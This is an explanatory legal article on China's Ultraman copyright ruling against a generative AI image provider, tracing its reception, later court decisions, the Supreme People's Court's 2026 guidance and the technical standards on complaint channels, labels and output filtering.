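# The Guangzhou Internet Court's Ultraman ruling: its reception and its influence on Chinese AI liability law

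## What the Guangzhou court decided and why it was called a world first

On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court, a trial court in southern China for disputes that arise online, held a company liable for copyright infringement because its website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The company had not built the AI model that produced the pictures but was a provider, meaning a company that offers a generative AI service to the public, whether or not the model is its own. The court ordered it to prevent further such pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. Chinese media soon described the judgment, case number (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu No. 113, as the first effective one of its kind in the world, and lawyers in Europe, the United States and Japan commented on it.

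### The parties and the prompts

Tsuburaya Productions, a Japanese company, owns the copyright in Ultraman, a franchise that began with a television series in 1966. Ultraman has something like cult status in China, according to Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, a blog post based on a full English translation of the judgment. Shanghai Character License Administrative Co. (SCLA) holds the exclusive licence for China, which includes the right to sue infringers. Twelve days after the judgment, SCLA sued again, this time against another AI platform, in the case that led to the Hangzhou ruling, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, which uses SCLA's Chinese name.

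The court withheld the defendant's name and gave its website a pseudonym, "Tab". The site had a chat function and an image generator, which used another company's model through a programming interface (API). SCLA described the image generator as a paid extra for members. The defendant replied that anyone could use it a limited number of times for free, that membership only lifted the limit, and that it had never collected a fee.

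SCLA found the pictures in late December 2023 by entering prompts itself. The legal researcher Wu Nan lists three of the prompts in the Japanese article *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* (呉 2025): requests to generate Ultraman, to combine Ultraman with long hair, and to generate Ultraman in an illustration style. Each time, the site returned a recognisable Ultraman that the user could download.

The defence could have objected that the plaintiff wrote the prompts. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) mentions that some defendants in American suits accuse copyright owners of practically hacking their systems with carefully crafted prompts; the law firm found it unclear whether anyone had asked the Guangzhou court to examine this. The accusation would have been weak against the prompts that Wu Nan reports. They name the character but don't describe him, so the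 stripes, the crystal and the shape of the eyes all came from the model.

### A fast court near the bottom of the hierarchy

China has three internet courts. The Hangzhou court opened in August 2017, and the Beijing and Guangzhou courts followed in September 2018 (Zhou 2018, *Judicial Interpretations of Provisions of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues*). Parties file their claims, exchange evidence and attend hearings online. In the Hangzhou court's first year, cases averaged 41 days and online hearings 28 minutes.

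By those figures, the Ultraman case was quick for an internet court, but not extraordinary. Bird & Bird counted one month and three days from filing to judgment, compared with six months to two years for ordinary civil litigation in China.

Internet courts hear first-instance cases that would otherwise go to basic-level courts, the lowest tier, and appeals go to an intermediate court. The Supreme People's Court restated this in rules that took effect on 1 November 2025, which also removed online copyright disputes from the internet courts' jurisdiction. A suit like SCLA's would now normally begin in an ordinary local court. The change was meant to focus internet courts on new and complex cases tied to the digital economy, according to China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025). Aaron Wininger, who translated the rules in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme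 People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright* (2025), guessed that the Supreme People's Court might no longer consider AI copyright cutting edge.

China has a civil-law system, in which courts apply statutes and a trial court's judgment does not bind other courts. Other judges may find the Guangzhou reasoning persuasive or ignore it. A law-firm newsletter on LexBlog advised AI developers to wait for a higher court's ruling or a judicial interpretation from the Supreme People's Court before treating anything as authoritative.

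### Ownership, access and similarity

Copyright protects the original expression in a work, which for a character like Ultraman means the way he is drawn. It gives the owner the exclusive right to do certain things with the work, such as copy or adapt it. Wu Nan explains that Chinese courts decide whether someone copied a work by checking whether the defendant had access to it and whether the result is substantially similar, meaning that it takes enough of the original expression to infringe.

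The court had little difficulty establishing ownership. It accepted the Ultraman figures as original artistic works, Tsuburaya had registered pictures of them with the Chinese copyright office, and SCLA had its licence.

The court inferred the defendant's access to Ultraman from the character's fame. Anyone in China could watch Ultraman on iQiyi and other large video sites, so the defendant could have seen him, and it offered no evidence to the contrary. This is the weakest step in the judgment. The defendant had not trained a model, and Wu Nan asks whether the website's access should count or the unnamed developer's. Wu Nan also doubts that a work's mere presence on the internet can prove access when a machine makes the picture. A LexBlog post interprets the court as meaning that the AI system had probably encountered an Ultraman image online.

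The presumption is hard to dispute for Ultraman, since a model that draws his chest armour on request must have learned it from somewhere. It would be weaker for an obscure illustrator whose style resembles many others. The presumption also spared SCLA from having to prove what was in a training set it could not inspect. Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world’s first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, see a similar advantage in the court's focus on the duty of care, meaning the precautions that a court expects of a provider. In their view, this focus shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendant and avoided evidentiary problems that European and American courts face.

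The court then compared ten generated images with Ultraman Tiga, a hero of the series, in what the judgment calls his composite form. The first three had Tiga's egg-shaped eyes on either side of a line running from a crystal on the forehead down to the mouth. They also had his silver body with coloured stripes and his V-shaped chest armour. The court found these three images substantially similar to Tiga and held that the defendant had infringed the reproduction right, which covers copying by any means, including digital.

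The other seven departed further from the original. Three kept the chest armour but looked like illustrations, and four combined Ultraman's typical features with cartoon characters owned by others. The court treated these pictures as adaptations because they kept part of the original expression and added something new. Only the owner of the adaptation right may make new works from an existing one, so the defendant had infringed that right as well.

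SCLA had also relied on a third right, that of dissemination through information networks, which covers putting a work online so that people can access it at a time and place of their choosing. Published accounts disagree on the outcome of this claim. Wolters Kluwer's blog post and the LexBlog newsletter both report a finding of infringement. *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (KWM), reports that the court did not address the claim, as do Bird & Bird, Wu Nan and Beijing East IP's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable Of Copyright Infringement* (2024). The second group is almost certainly right, because it also gives the court's reason, which was that the situation was new and the reproduction and adaptation rights already covered the conduct.

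The choice of rights matters because, in the LexBlog author's view, a company that only gives the public access to someone else's system looks more like a disseminator than a copyist. Whether a provider directly infringes at all later became the most contested point in the case.

### Fault and the Interim Measures

The court needed only to find infringement to order the defendant to stop. To decide on compensation, it also considered whether the defendant was at fault, and it took its standard from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. These administrative rules, in force since 15 August 2023, are China's first specifically on generative AI and regulate how companies run their services. According to KWM, no court had interpreted them before.

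The defendant argued that the Interim Measures on generative AI services did not apply to it because the model belonged to someone else. That argument failed because Article 22 expressly defines providers to include those who offer generative AI through a programming interface. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* adds that the court cited Article 14, under which a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, correct the problem, for instance by training the model further, and report the content to the authorities.

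The court found that the defendant had neglected three precautions:

- **A complaint channel.** Article 15 requires an accessible way to complain and a published procedure. On the day of the trial Tab still had none, which made it hard for SCLA to object without suing.
- **A warning to users.** Article 4 requires respect for intellectual property. Users may not realise that a generated picture can infringe, so in the court's view the provider should have told them, in its terms of service or elsewhere, not to use the service to infringe other people's copyright.
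- **A conspicuous label.** Article 12, together with earlier rules on synthetic media, requires providers to mark generated images that might mislead the public. The court held that labels protect copyright owners too, who can then recognise AI-made pictures and choose how to act against them.

A warning or a label would not have stopped the model from drawing Ultraman, and a complaint channel would have helped only after someone complained. The LexBlog newsletter presents the provider's failure to take these precautions as part of the basis for liability. Bird & Bird gives it a smaller role, in the assessment of damages, which fits the order of the judgment better because the court found both infringements before it considered fault. On this reading, a provider that had taken all three precautions could have avoided paying damages but would still have been ordered to stop infringing.

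### The orders and what they left open

The defendant removed the pictures and blocked prompts containing the word "Ultraman" as soon as it received the court papers. At trial, however, SCLA showed that users could get round the filter with related words such as "Tiga". The court therefore ordered the company to take technical measures that stop the service from returning pictures substantially similar to the works in the case when people make normal use of prompts related to Ultraman. Bird & Bird gives keyword filters as an example of such measures, while HFG reads the order as leaving users free to type the words. Ghosh (2024), in *Ultrainfringing*, noted that American courts have struggled with similar questions over YouTube's filters, above all how much filtering is enough and what triggers the duty to filter. The Guangzhou standard settles neither question, since parties can still argue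 over whether a new workaround counts as "normal" use.

SCLA also asked the court to order the Ultraman material deleted from the training data. The court refused because the defendant had not trained the model. SCLA had not sued the developer, so no party to the case could have carried out such an order.

For the same reason, the court did not rule on the largest question in AI copyright, whether training a model on protected works without permission is an infringement. It also did not consider whether an exception such as fair use might excuse training, or how a developer and a provider should share liability. The Interim Measures, as quoted in Xinmin Weekly (2025), require providers to train with data and base models from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights. They do not specify whether training on protected works without permission counts as infringement.

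The court awarded SCLA 10,000 yuan, including expenses, of the 300,000 it had asked for. SCLA also had to pay 1,400 of the 2,900 yuan in court fees. The court could not establish SCLA's loss or the defendant's profit from the evidence, so it set the award at its discretion. It gave weight to Ultraman's fame and SCLA's costs in gathering evidence, but reduced the award because the defendant's filter was partly effective and the pictures had limited reach.

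The judgment ends with a passage on industrial policy, in which the judges wrote that generative AI is at an early stage and that "it is unwise to overburden service providers with duties". They said providers should take precautions that are reasonable and affordable. Zhou Chengxiong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences nevertheless feared that the legal risk would discourage investment and widen China's gap with other leading AI powers. An obligation to keep one character out of a model's output, repeated for every character whose owner sues, is a better reason for that fear than the 10,000 yuan award.

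### How the "world first" label spread

Zhou Chengxiong's remarks appeared in Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* (2024), the article that did the most to spread the "world first" label abroad. The state-run newspaper published it in English on 27 February and credited the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese business daily that had published its own report by 26 February. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak repeated Global Times' claim in *Chinese court issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement*.

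The translation "legally binding" in the headline could easily lead an English reader to think that the Guangzhou ruling is a precedent other courts must follow, which it is not. The Chinese phrase, which the legal news digest Delilegal used in its own report, means that a judgment has taken effect. A first-instance judgment in China takes effect and binds the parties if nobody appeals within the time allowed, normally fifteen days from service.

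Lawyers treated the world-first claim with varying caution. Beijing East IP repeated it in full. Bird & Bird put "world's first decision" in its headline but "China's first ruling" in the text. KWM and Linklaters' *China* described the ruling only as a first for China. The Fashion Law's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform* (2024) attributed even that narrower claim to others. The note to the bilingual edition of the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) judgment is the most careful, calling it "possibly the first case ever" in which a court held a company directly liable for running a generative AI service.

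The "world first" claim holds up reasonably well if it is limited to final judgments against providers over what their systems generate. The Beijing Internet Court's decision of November 2023 concerned whether a person can own copyright in a picture made with AI, not a provider's liability. Wu Nan counted more than a dozen American suits pending in July 2024, none of which had reached judgment. The London and Munich rulings that WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, singled out in its news for judges came in 2025. But none of the writers who called the ruling a world first describes a search of other countries' courts, so the evidence supports only "first known".

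## Who infringes, the user or the provider

In November 2023, a few months before the Guangzhou ruling, the Beijing Internet Court decided in Li v. Liu that a person who makes a picture with AI can be its author. That decision is hard to reconcile with treating the provider as the one who copies Ultraman, because if the user makes the picture by typing the prompt, the user would seem to be the one who copies. Two later courts treated the provider as a helper at most, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that does not fully adopt either view.

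### The user as author

In February 2023 Li used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic picture of a young woman at dusk and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. A few days later Liu used the picture without Li's watermark to illustrate an online article, and Li sued. In *涉人工智能典型案例*, its collection of AI cases, the Beijing Internet Court (2025) describes how Li chose a model, wrote prompts and negative prompts (descriptions of what the picture should not contain) and set parameters. The court tried the software and found that changing a single prompt or parameter produced a different picture.

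In *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, Zhang Jinping (2025), a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, quotes some of Li's prompts. Li had asked for a "Japanese idol" in a "cool pose", excluded "painting" and "cartoon", and revised the prompts three times before settling on a result. The judges found that Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the composition through the parameters, so the picture expressed Li's own choices. They conceded that the prompts did not specify the exact lines and colours, but reasoned that a photographer gets the copyright in a smartphone photograph even though the phone automates most of the process.

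Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, calls the case a landmark but argues against protecting AI output at all. Zhang lists three later judgments that took the same approach. In one of them, about pictures of art chairs, the plaintiff lost for lack of evidence of the prompts and the creative process. The Guangzhou Internet Court denied protection to an AI illustration on similar grounds, according to a June 2026 newsletter by the law firm Merits & Tree. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026) are sceptical even when users have kept good records. They argue that the machine weakens the causal link between a person's actions and the output, and that a long prompt does not necessarily restore it.

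### Whether both rulings can be right

The Beijing and Guangzhou judgments are easy to reconcile on their facts. Li made a series of choices, whereas SCLA typed little more than a name. Nothing in Li v. Liu suggests that a user who asks for Ultraman becomes the author of details such as the character's chest armour.

The harder case is a user who works as carefully as Li did and still gets a recognisable Ultraman. Authorship depends on whose original choices the picture expresses, but direct infringement depends on who did the act reserved to the copyright owner. Zhang argues that under existing rules the direct infringer is whoever directly generates the final expression, which is the provider, whether or not the user owns copyright in the result. Under Chinese law the user can own copyright while the provider infringes, because an unauthorised adaptation can still be a protected work. According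 to Zhang, a user in the United States cannot claim copyright in an infringing picture.

So a user could own a picture that the provider pays damages for. Zhang worries that people will exploit this by generating thousands of pictures and suing anyone who reuses them, then blaming the provider whenever one turns out to infringe.

Zhang traces the problem to the comparison with photography. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had arranged the pose, costume and lighting. The camera only recorded what he had arranged, so it made sense to look for originality in what he had conceived. Zhang warns that if courts treat a prompt like Sarony's arrangement, they will end up comparing prompts rather than pictures when they test for copying. They would also have to shift direct liability from the person who executes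 an idea to the person who conceives it. The analogy doesn't fit an image model, because the model turns words into a picture by statistical rules that the user doesn't control.

Zhang would therefore grant a user copyright only if the user's idea was concrete enough, the user had reasonable control over how the model carried it out, and records of the process survived. This test would also be useful in infringement cases, because a user who had proved that much control to claim copyright could hardly deny it when accused of copying.

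Zhang also comes closest to defending the Guangzhou court's approach. A camera maker has no part in the photographs taken after it sells the camera, but an AI provider runs its service for every picture. That is a good reason to treat the provider as more than a toolmaker, though it applies better to a company that runs its own model than to one that passes prompts to another company's model.

### The provider as intermediary

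Xiong Qi (2025), a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, takes the opposite position in *Copyright Infringement Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Platforms*. Xiong wants courts to treat AI platforms as network service providers, the legal category for companies that store or link to other people's material. A "safe harbour" protects these companies from liability for users' infringement as long as they neither knew nor should have known of it and act promptly when the copyright owner notifies them.

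Xiong's argument is based on how little the platform decides. The platform doesn't store a finished Ultraman picture on its server, and it can't foresee the picture, since the same prompt can give different results. In Xiong's view, a company that uses someone else's model takes no part in the generation. The platform also doesn't make the picture available to the public, because it delivers the picture to one user, who may or may not post it. Xiong compares the platform to a search engine, which also responds automatically to whatever people type.

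The comparison fails because a search engine leads to a page that someone else put online, whereas no infringing picture existed to link to until the user of Tab, the Guangzhou defendant's site, pressed the button. Xiong's point about the public is a good answer to a claim under the dissemination right, but the Guangzhou court based liability on reproduction and adaptation. Unpredictability is also a weak excuse when the prompt "Ultraman" reliably produces pictures of Ultraman. Xiong partly concedes this by accepting that a platform may have to modify its model where a particular prompt keeps producing infringing content.

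Treating the provider only as a contributory infringer raises a further difficulty, because contributory infringement requires that someone else infringe. Chinese copyright law lets people use published works for their own study and enjoyment. If that exception covers fans who generate images of Ultraman and don't share them, the provider has not contributed to any infringement by serving them, even if there are many of them.

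Xiong is more persuasive about the Interim Measures. Article 22 describes providers as offering a service, while Article 9 gives them the responsibilities of content producers. Xiong objects that these are administrative rules for public-law purposes such as security, and should not be used to decide who infringes copyright. Because the Guangzhou court used the Measures only to assess fault, the objection weakens the award of compensation more than the finding of direct liability.

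Whether the user or the provider infringes is still disputed. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, present the Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai judgments as a single debate over whether the safe harbour covers AI platforms. *Nanhu Intellectual Property News* (中南财经政法大学知识产权研究中心, 2026) lists a recent law-journal article whose title rejects applying network-infringement rules to generative AI services.

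### When the user trains the model

The Hangzhou ruling of 25 September 2024 concerned a different kind of service. Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026), of the law firm Jincheng Tongda, describe the case in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*. The platform offered base models and a tool for training LoRA models, small add-ons that make an image model produce a particular character or style. A user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained a LoRA model on them and published it, and other users could then generate images of Ultraman with it.

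SCLA argued for direct infringement, as it had in Guangzhou, but the Hangzhou Internet Court held that liability depends on the type of service and on what each party did. The platform had not put the pictures online itself. According to Xiong, the court also held that a platform has no automatic duty to check users' prompts in advance. But it found this platform liable for contributory infringement because it had not taken reasonable care over the infringing pictures and models that its users published. The platform had to delete them and pay 30,000 yuan, three times the Guangzhou award.

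In the Hangzhou case a user put Ultraman into the system, while in the Guangzhou case the character was already in the model, so the two rulings do not flatly contradict each other. Cai and Qiu blur this difference when they write that users supplied the training material in all three Chinese cases, though they also report that visitors to Tab supplied only instructions.

The Hangzhou court refused SCLA's broader request that the platform delete all its Ultraman material and data. It reasoned that training generally serves to learn patterns and styles from earlier works, and that the system keeps those works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. Such use may count as fair use unless there is evidence that it aims to reproduce the original expression, interferes with the work's normal use or unreasonably harms the owner.

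These remarks give only weak support for a right to train. The court made them while deciding on remedies, in a case about a user's add-on rather than a developer's base model. SCLA appealed only on other points, such as unfair competition, so the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024 without reviewing the remarks. Cai and Qiu add that Article 24 of the Copyright Law permits unlicensed use only in situations that legislation lists, and that training is not among them. A 2011 Supreme People's Court policy document contains a more flexible test, similar to the American fair use test, but lawyers disagree on whether it can extend the list.

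The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court ruled differently on 29 April 2026 in an appeal over Medusa, a character in the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user had captured more than twenty pictures of her, trained two LoRA models on them and offered the models for sale. The court held the user liable but not the platform, which in its view had supplied only a technical service and had taken adequate precautions. It also found that judging whether a picture was too similar to Medusa took more discernment than a platform would exercise with ordinary attention. That last reason would be weaker in a case about Ultraman, because few moderators in China would find the similarity so hard to judge.

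The court defined the reproduction right as the right to control whether a work reappears, and held that training a LoRA model on a work infringes that right only when the model produces something substantially similar. Until then, the model contains a statistical compression that may never yield the original. This view of infringement is narrower than Hangzhou's, because a developer whose model reproduces nothing needs no fair-use defence against a claim of copying.

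The court in the Medusa case took a new approach to who copies. It held the person who had trained the add-on responsible, even though other people could enter the prompts that made Medusa reappear and the platform provided the technology. By that reasoning, the natural defendant in the Guangzhou case would have been the unnamed company that trained the model.

### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

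On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its 2026 Opinions, 24 articles on AI disputes that took effect the same day. *技术不是“免责牌”* (People's Court Daily, 2026) calls them a normative document. They therefore guide judges but are not binding as a judicial interpretation would be, and a judgment that follows them still needs a basis in statute. Lower courts still have strong reason to follow them because they come from the country's highest court.

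Under Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's text, a party is liable for harm involving AI only if it was at fault, unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. Sun Haoliang (2026), of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, welcomes this as a barrier to judges who might impose strict liability too readily. The rule is consistent with the Guangzhou court's approach to compensation but fits less well with the court's order to stop infringing, which did not depend on fault.

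Article 12, on copyright, directs courts to divide responsibility between developers, providers and users according to several factors. Another People's Court Daily report lists these as the type of service, the characteristics of the industry, the source of the training data, each party's degree of participation, the precautions taken and the profits made. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said at the press conference that liability should match a party's control and duty of care. Nobody can escape liability merely because a machine made the picture, Beijing Youth Daily reported. A user infringes by generating something substantially similar to a work that the user knew or should have known, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

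The factors do not mention direct or contributory infringement, and a judge could use them to find either. Fang Jianzhong (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, complains that the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply. Judges using the factors must at least consider who supplied the training data, the fact that best distinguishes the Guangzhou case from the two LoRA cases.

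The rules on evidence are firmer. The copyright owner must offer initial proof, including that this AI generated the picture and that the picture is substantially similar to the work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the business news outlet Yicai that this requirement was the most groundbreaking part, because it opens the "black box" to the courts. The requirement also puts the burden on the company that has the records, whereas the Guangzhou court had put it on a website that had not trained a model.

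News reports have sometimes confused the copyright rule with Article 7, which concerns reputation, privacy and other personality rights. Under Article 7, a provider whose system automatically generates a false accusation, for example, is liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to act in time. The drafters acknowledged borrowing this rule from the safe harbour, reasoning that AI infringement closely resembles older kinds of online infringement. Xiong draws the same analogy, but the court did not write it into Article 12. Providers in copyright cases may still try to invoke Article 7, because it also covers users who maliciously prompt a system into producing infringing content, and that passage does not expressly mention personality rights. China Youth Daily, however, reports that the passage applies only to those rights. Providers that wait for a notice take a risk either way, because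 the court's judicial committee said that judges may still hold companies liable for ignoring obvious infringement.

The court did not decide whether AI output can have copyright or whether training on works without permission infringes it. According to Yicai's summary of the court's official commentary, supporters of allowing such training compare it to human learning and argue that a developer could never reach all the scattered copyright owners. Opponents answer that models sometimes reproduce works or compete with them, and that existing copyright exceptions do not cover training. The commentary also reports no consensus on whether AI output meets the human creation and originality requirements, so Li v. Liu remains persuasive but unconfirmed. The court plans to address both questions through reference cases. MLex's *China's latest copyright strategy calls for rules on training data,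 generative AI* (2026) reports that China's copyright regulator has also made them a priority in its new five-year plan.

It is hard to trace how much of this comes from the Ultraman cases. The drafters went through the rules in the People's Court Case Database, the Supreme People's Court's collection of reference cases. People's Court Daily's account of their work singles out two disputes over AI hallucinations, but neither it nor Yicai's report on the commentary mentions either Ultraman ruling.

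### "Generate an Ultraman" under the three tests

Suppose that a user types "generate an Ultraman" on a website that calls another firm's model, and the site returns a recognisable Ultraman.

Under the Guangzhou ruling, the website has copied Ultraman. It must prevent further copies even if it was careful, and it also owes compensation if it was careless. The finding of infringement does not depend on what the user does with the picture.

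The answer is less certain under the Hangzhou approach. No user here has uploaded pictures of Ultraman or published a LoRA model, which was the conduct the Hangzhou platform was held liable for. The website may be a contributory infringer if the user posts the picture and the site knew or should have known what was happening, but there may be no infringement to contribute to if the user keeps the picture private. However, the Hangzhou court also said that providers must guard against infringing output and that different services should be treated differently, so it might have followed the Guangzhou court on these facts.

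Under the 2026 Opinions, a judge would consider all three parties. The user obviously knows Ultraman and infringes unless an exception applies, such as one that might cover private enjoyment. The website contributed no training data and little to the drawing, but it chose the model, offered the service and could filter the results. If it took no precautions, it would probably have to pay damages, much as in Guangzhou. If it took sensible precautions, it could argue more strongly than before the Opinions that someone else is at fault.

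The provider would most likely point to the developer. SCLA did not sue the developer, but a plaintiff today would have good reason to sue it as well as the provider, because the developer would have to disclose its training records to deny infringement.

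## What providers must do, and what they have done

The 2026 Opinions tell judges to consider what precautions a provider took. Technical documents for companies that file an AI service with the regulator describe such precautions in the most detail. They cover all three measures that the Guangzhou court found missing on Tab and, less fully, the filtering it ordered.

### From the judgment to the technical standards

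On 29 February 2024, three weeks after the judgment, China's national cybersecurity standards committee (SAC/TC260) published TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Providers follow it in the safety assessment they submit with a filing. The committee later developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025.

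The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. But regulators use it in filing and testing, which gives companies a strong reason to comply. In a note to their English version, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that the stricter clauses are enforceable in such a competitive industry.

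| Measure | Interim Measures (2023) | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint channel | Article 15 | 5.2(b)(3), 7(f) | 4.2.2(c), 6.4 |
| Warning to users | Article 4 | 5.2(b)(4) | 4.2.2(d) |
| Label | Article 12 | 7(d) | 5.2(e) |
| Filter | Article 14 | 7(g)(1) | 6.5(a) |

A provider needs a complaint channel with a contact point, published rules and a deadline for dealing with complaints. The 2025 standard also requires a channel specifically for intellectual property. Assessors open the service to see whether it displays the channel, then check the logs for signs that the company changed its policy in response to complaints. Tab would have failed the first check. The 2024 document had also recommended letting outsiders use the channel to ask what was in the training data, which would have been the most useful part for a company like SCLA, but the 2025 standard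 leaves this out.

The warning is the easiest of the measures, since a provider only has to add a passage to its user agreement. The Guangzhou court wanted providers to tell users not to infringe. Both technical documents instead require the agreement to explain the intellectual property risks of using generated content and set out who is responsible for what. Such a clause may protect the provider in a dispute with its own user, but it can't bind a copyright owner who never agreed to it.

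Labelling requirements have changed the most since the judgment. The China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label. One is an easily visible notice on the picture. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and, according to a summary by state broadcaster CCTV, includes the provider's name or code and a content number. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard that took effect the same day, sets out the technical method.

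The Guangzhou court asked only that copyright owners be able to recognise AI-made pictures. The hidden label also lets an owner who finds an Ultraman picture on social media look up which service made it, provided the metadata survives. A screenshot removes the metadata. Article 9 of the labelling measures lets providers supply pictures without the visible label at a user's request, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

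### Blocking a name and blocking a character

No technical document has an equivalent of the Guangzhou court's filtering order. The 2025 standard requires providers to screen what users type for "illegal or unhealthy information", using keywords, classification models or other means. The standard defines that phrase to include intellectual property infringement, so the duty formally covers copyright.

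The recommended test methods give copyright much less weight. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates. But it only has to cover 17 risks, all political, social or related to discrimination, so a provider can meet the recommendation without listing any fictional characters.

Providers also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 20 on intellectual property, or 1% of a bank of the minimum size. Assessors pick at least 1,000 questions at random, and the model passes if at least 90% of its answers are free of the listed risks. If the bank meets only the minimums, a model that generated the requested character every time would lose about one percentage point. Assessors must also type some intellectual property questions into the service itself, but the standard sets no number or pass mark for this check.

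A provider complying with an order like the Guangzhou court's has to build more than the standard describes. A list of forbidden words is an obvious start, but users can get round it, as they could on Tab, because an image model can connect a character's appearance with the names of related characters, names in other languages and plain descriptions of the costume. A word list also does nothing about an uploaded picture of Ultraman, and some services accept images instead of words. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 reference images at once, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

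Checking the output fits the order better, because the order concerned similar pictures rather than particular words. The provider compares each generated picture with reference pictures of the character and withholds any that are too similar. This catches pictures generated from descriptions and uploads as well as from names. However, the provider has to decide how similar is too similar, which even judges disagree about, and it may block silver superheroes who aren't Ultraman. It also needs reference pictures of every character it is supposed to protect, which in practice the owners would have to supply.

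There is little measured evidence of how well these safeguards work. In early 2025, Jiang Zhenhui and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong tested 22 image models, including several Chinese ones, with unsafe prompts, some of which involved copyright infringement. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best safety score, followed by Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, while some popular models did poorly. The results show that safeguards were uneven, but the score combined copyright with other risks, such as discrimination and privacy, so it doesn't measure how often a name filter fails. Developers have since replaced all these models.

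PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, a news item on a Russian games site, describes a more recent study with a more encouraging result: Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use Hollywood's intellectual property. The account is second-hand, and famous film characters are the easiest case because a developer knows which ones to expect. Still, the result suggests that a developer can do much better than Tab's operator did with its one-word filter.

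### Firms that cannot change the model

ByteDance can retrain Seedance, but the company behind Tab could control only the inputs and outputs of another firm's model. Critics of the Guangzhou approach can reasonably object that it puts duties on small firms that have little power over the cause of the problem.

The objection is weak for the complaint channel, the warning and the visible label, none of which requires access to the model. It is stronger for filtering, where the work grows with every character whose owner complains. It is strongest for the technical documents, which define a service provider broadly enough to include a small website that uses another company's model. Such a website would need a person in charge of intellectual property, a keyword list updated weekly, a question bank updated monthly, and monitoring staff in proportion to its size.

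A reseller has almost no influence over whether it meets the 90% pass rate for "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. If the reseller adds a good filter, its users see fewer infringing pictures, but the score stays the same. It can improve the score only by persuading its supplier to change the model or by switching suppliers.

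The 2024 document dealt with this problem in two ways. A provider could mark a requirement as not applicable if it gave reasons, and anyone relying on another company's foundation model had to choose one that the developer had filed with the regulator, so a small firm could at least start from a filed model. The requirements in the 2025 standard no longer include the clause on filed models.

It would be more efficient for the developer to add the filter, because one fix would protect every website that uses the model. In the Guangzhou case, however, SCLA sued only the website.

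### The buyer of a synthetic voice

In April 2024, two months after the Guangzhou ruling, the Beijing Internet Court considered how much a company must answer for AI that it bought from someone else. A voice actor surnamed Yin had discovered that works circulating on well-known apps used Yin's voice, although Yin had never recorded them. The Beijing Internet Court's case collection describes how the voice got there:

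- A media company had hired Yin to make sound recordings and owned the copyright in them. It passed the audio to a software company.
- The software company used one of the recordings to build a text-to-speech product, which it sold on a third company's cloud platform.
- A technology company ran the service where Yin's voice turned up. It had bought the product through a reseller and connected to it through a programming interface, without altering it.

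Yin sued all five companies. The court held that the law protects a synthetic voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect its tone, intonation and style with a particular person. The media company's copyright in a recording did not entitle it to let others make an AI version of the voice. The media company and the software company had to compensate Yin.

The court found that the cloud platform, the reseller and the company that ran the service were not at fault, so they paid nothing. The company that ran the service still had to apologise in writing, as did the software company. As in the Guangzhou ruling, a party could have obligations even if it was not at fault.

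The company that used Yin's voice and the company behind Tab both offered the public a service based on another firm's AI, which they accessed through a programming interface and had no part in building. Of the two, the courts found only the company behind Tab at fault.

The court's summary doesn't explain in detail why there was no fault, but recognisability is the most likely reason for the difference. A business that buys a finished voice product through a reseller has little reason to suspect that the speaker never agreed, whereas anyone who runs an image generator in China can expect requests for Ultraman, usually by name.

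Another case in the same collection supports this explanation. A company hired a livestreamer to promote its books, and the livestreamer's video combined footage of a well-known education expert with an AI copy of the expert's voice. The court held the company jointly liable even though it hadn't made the video, because it could review its promoters' content and should have checked whether the expert had agreed.

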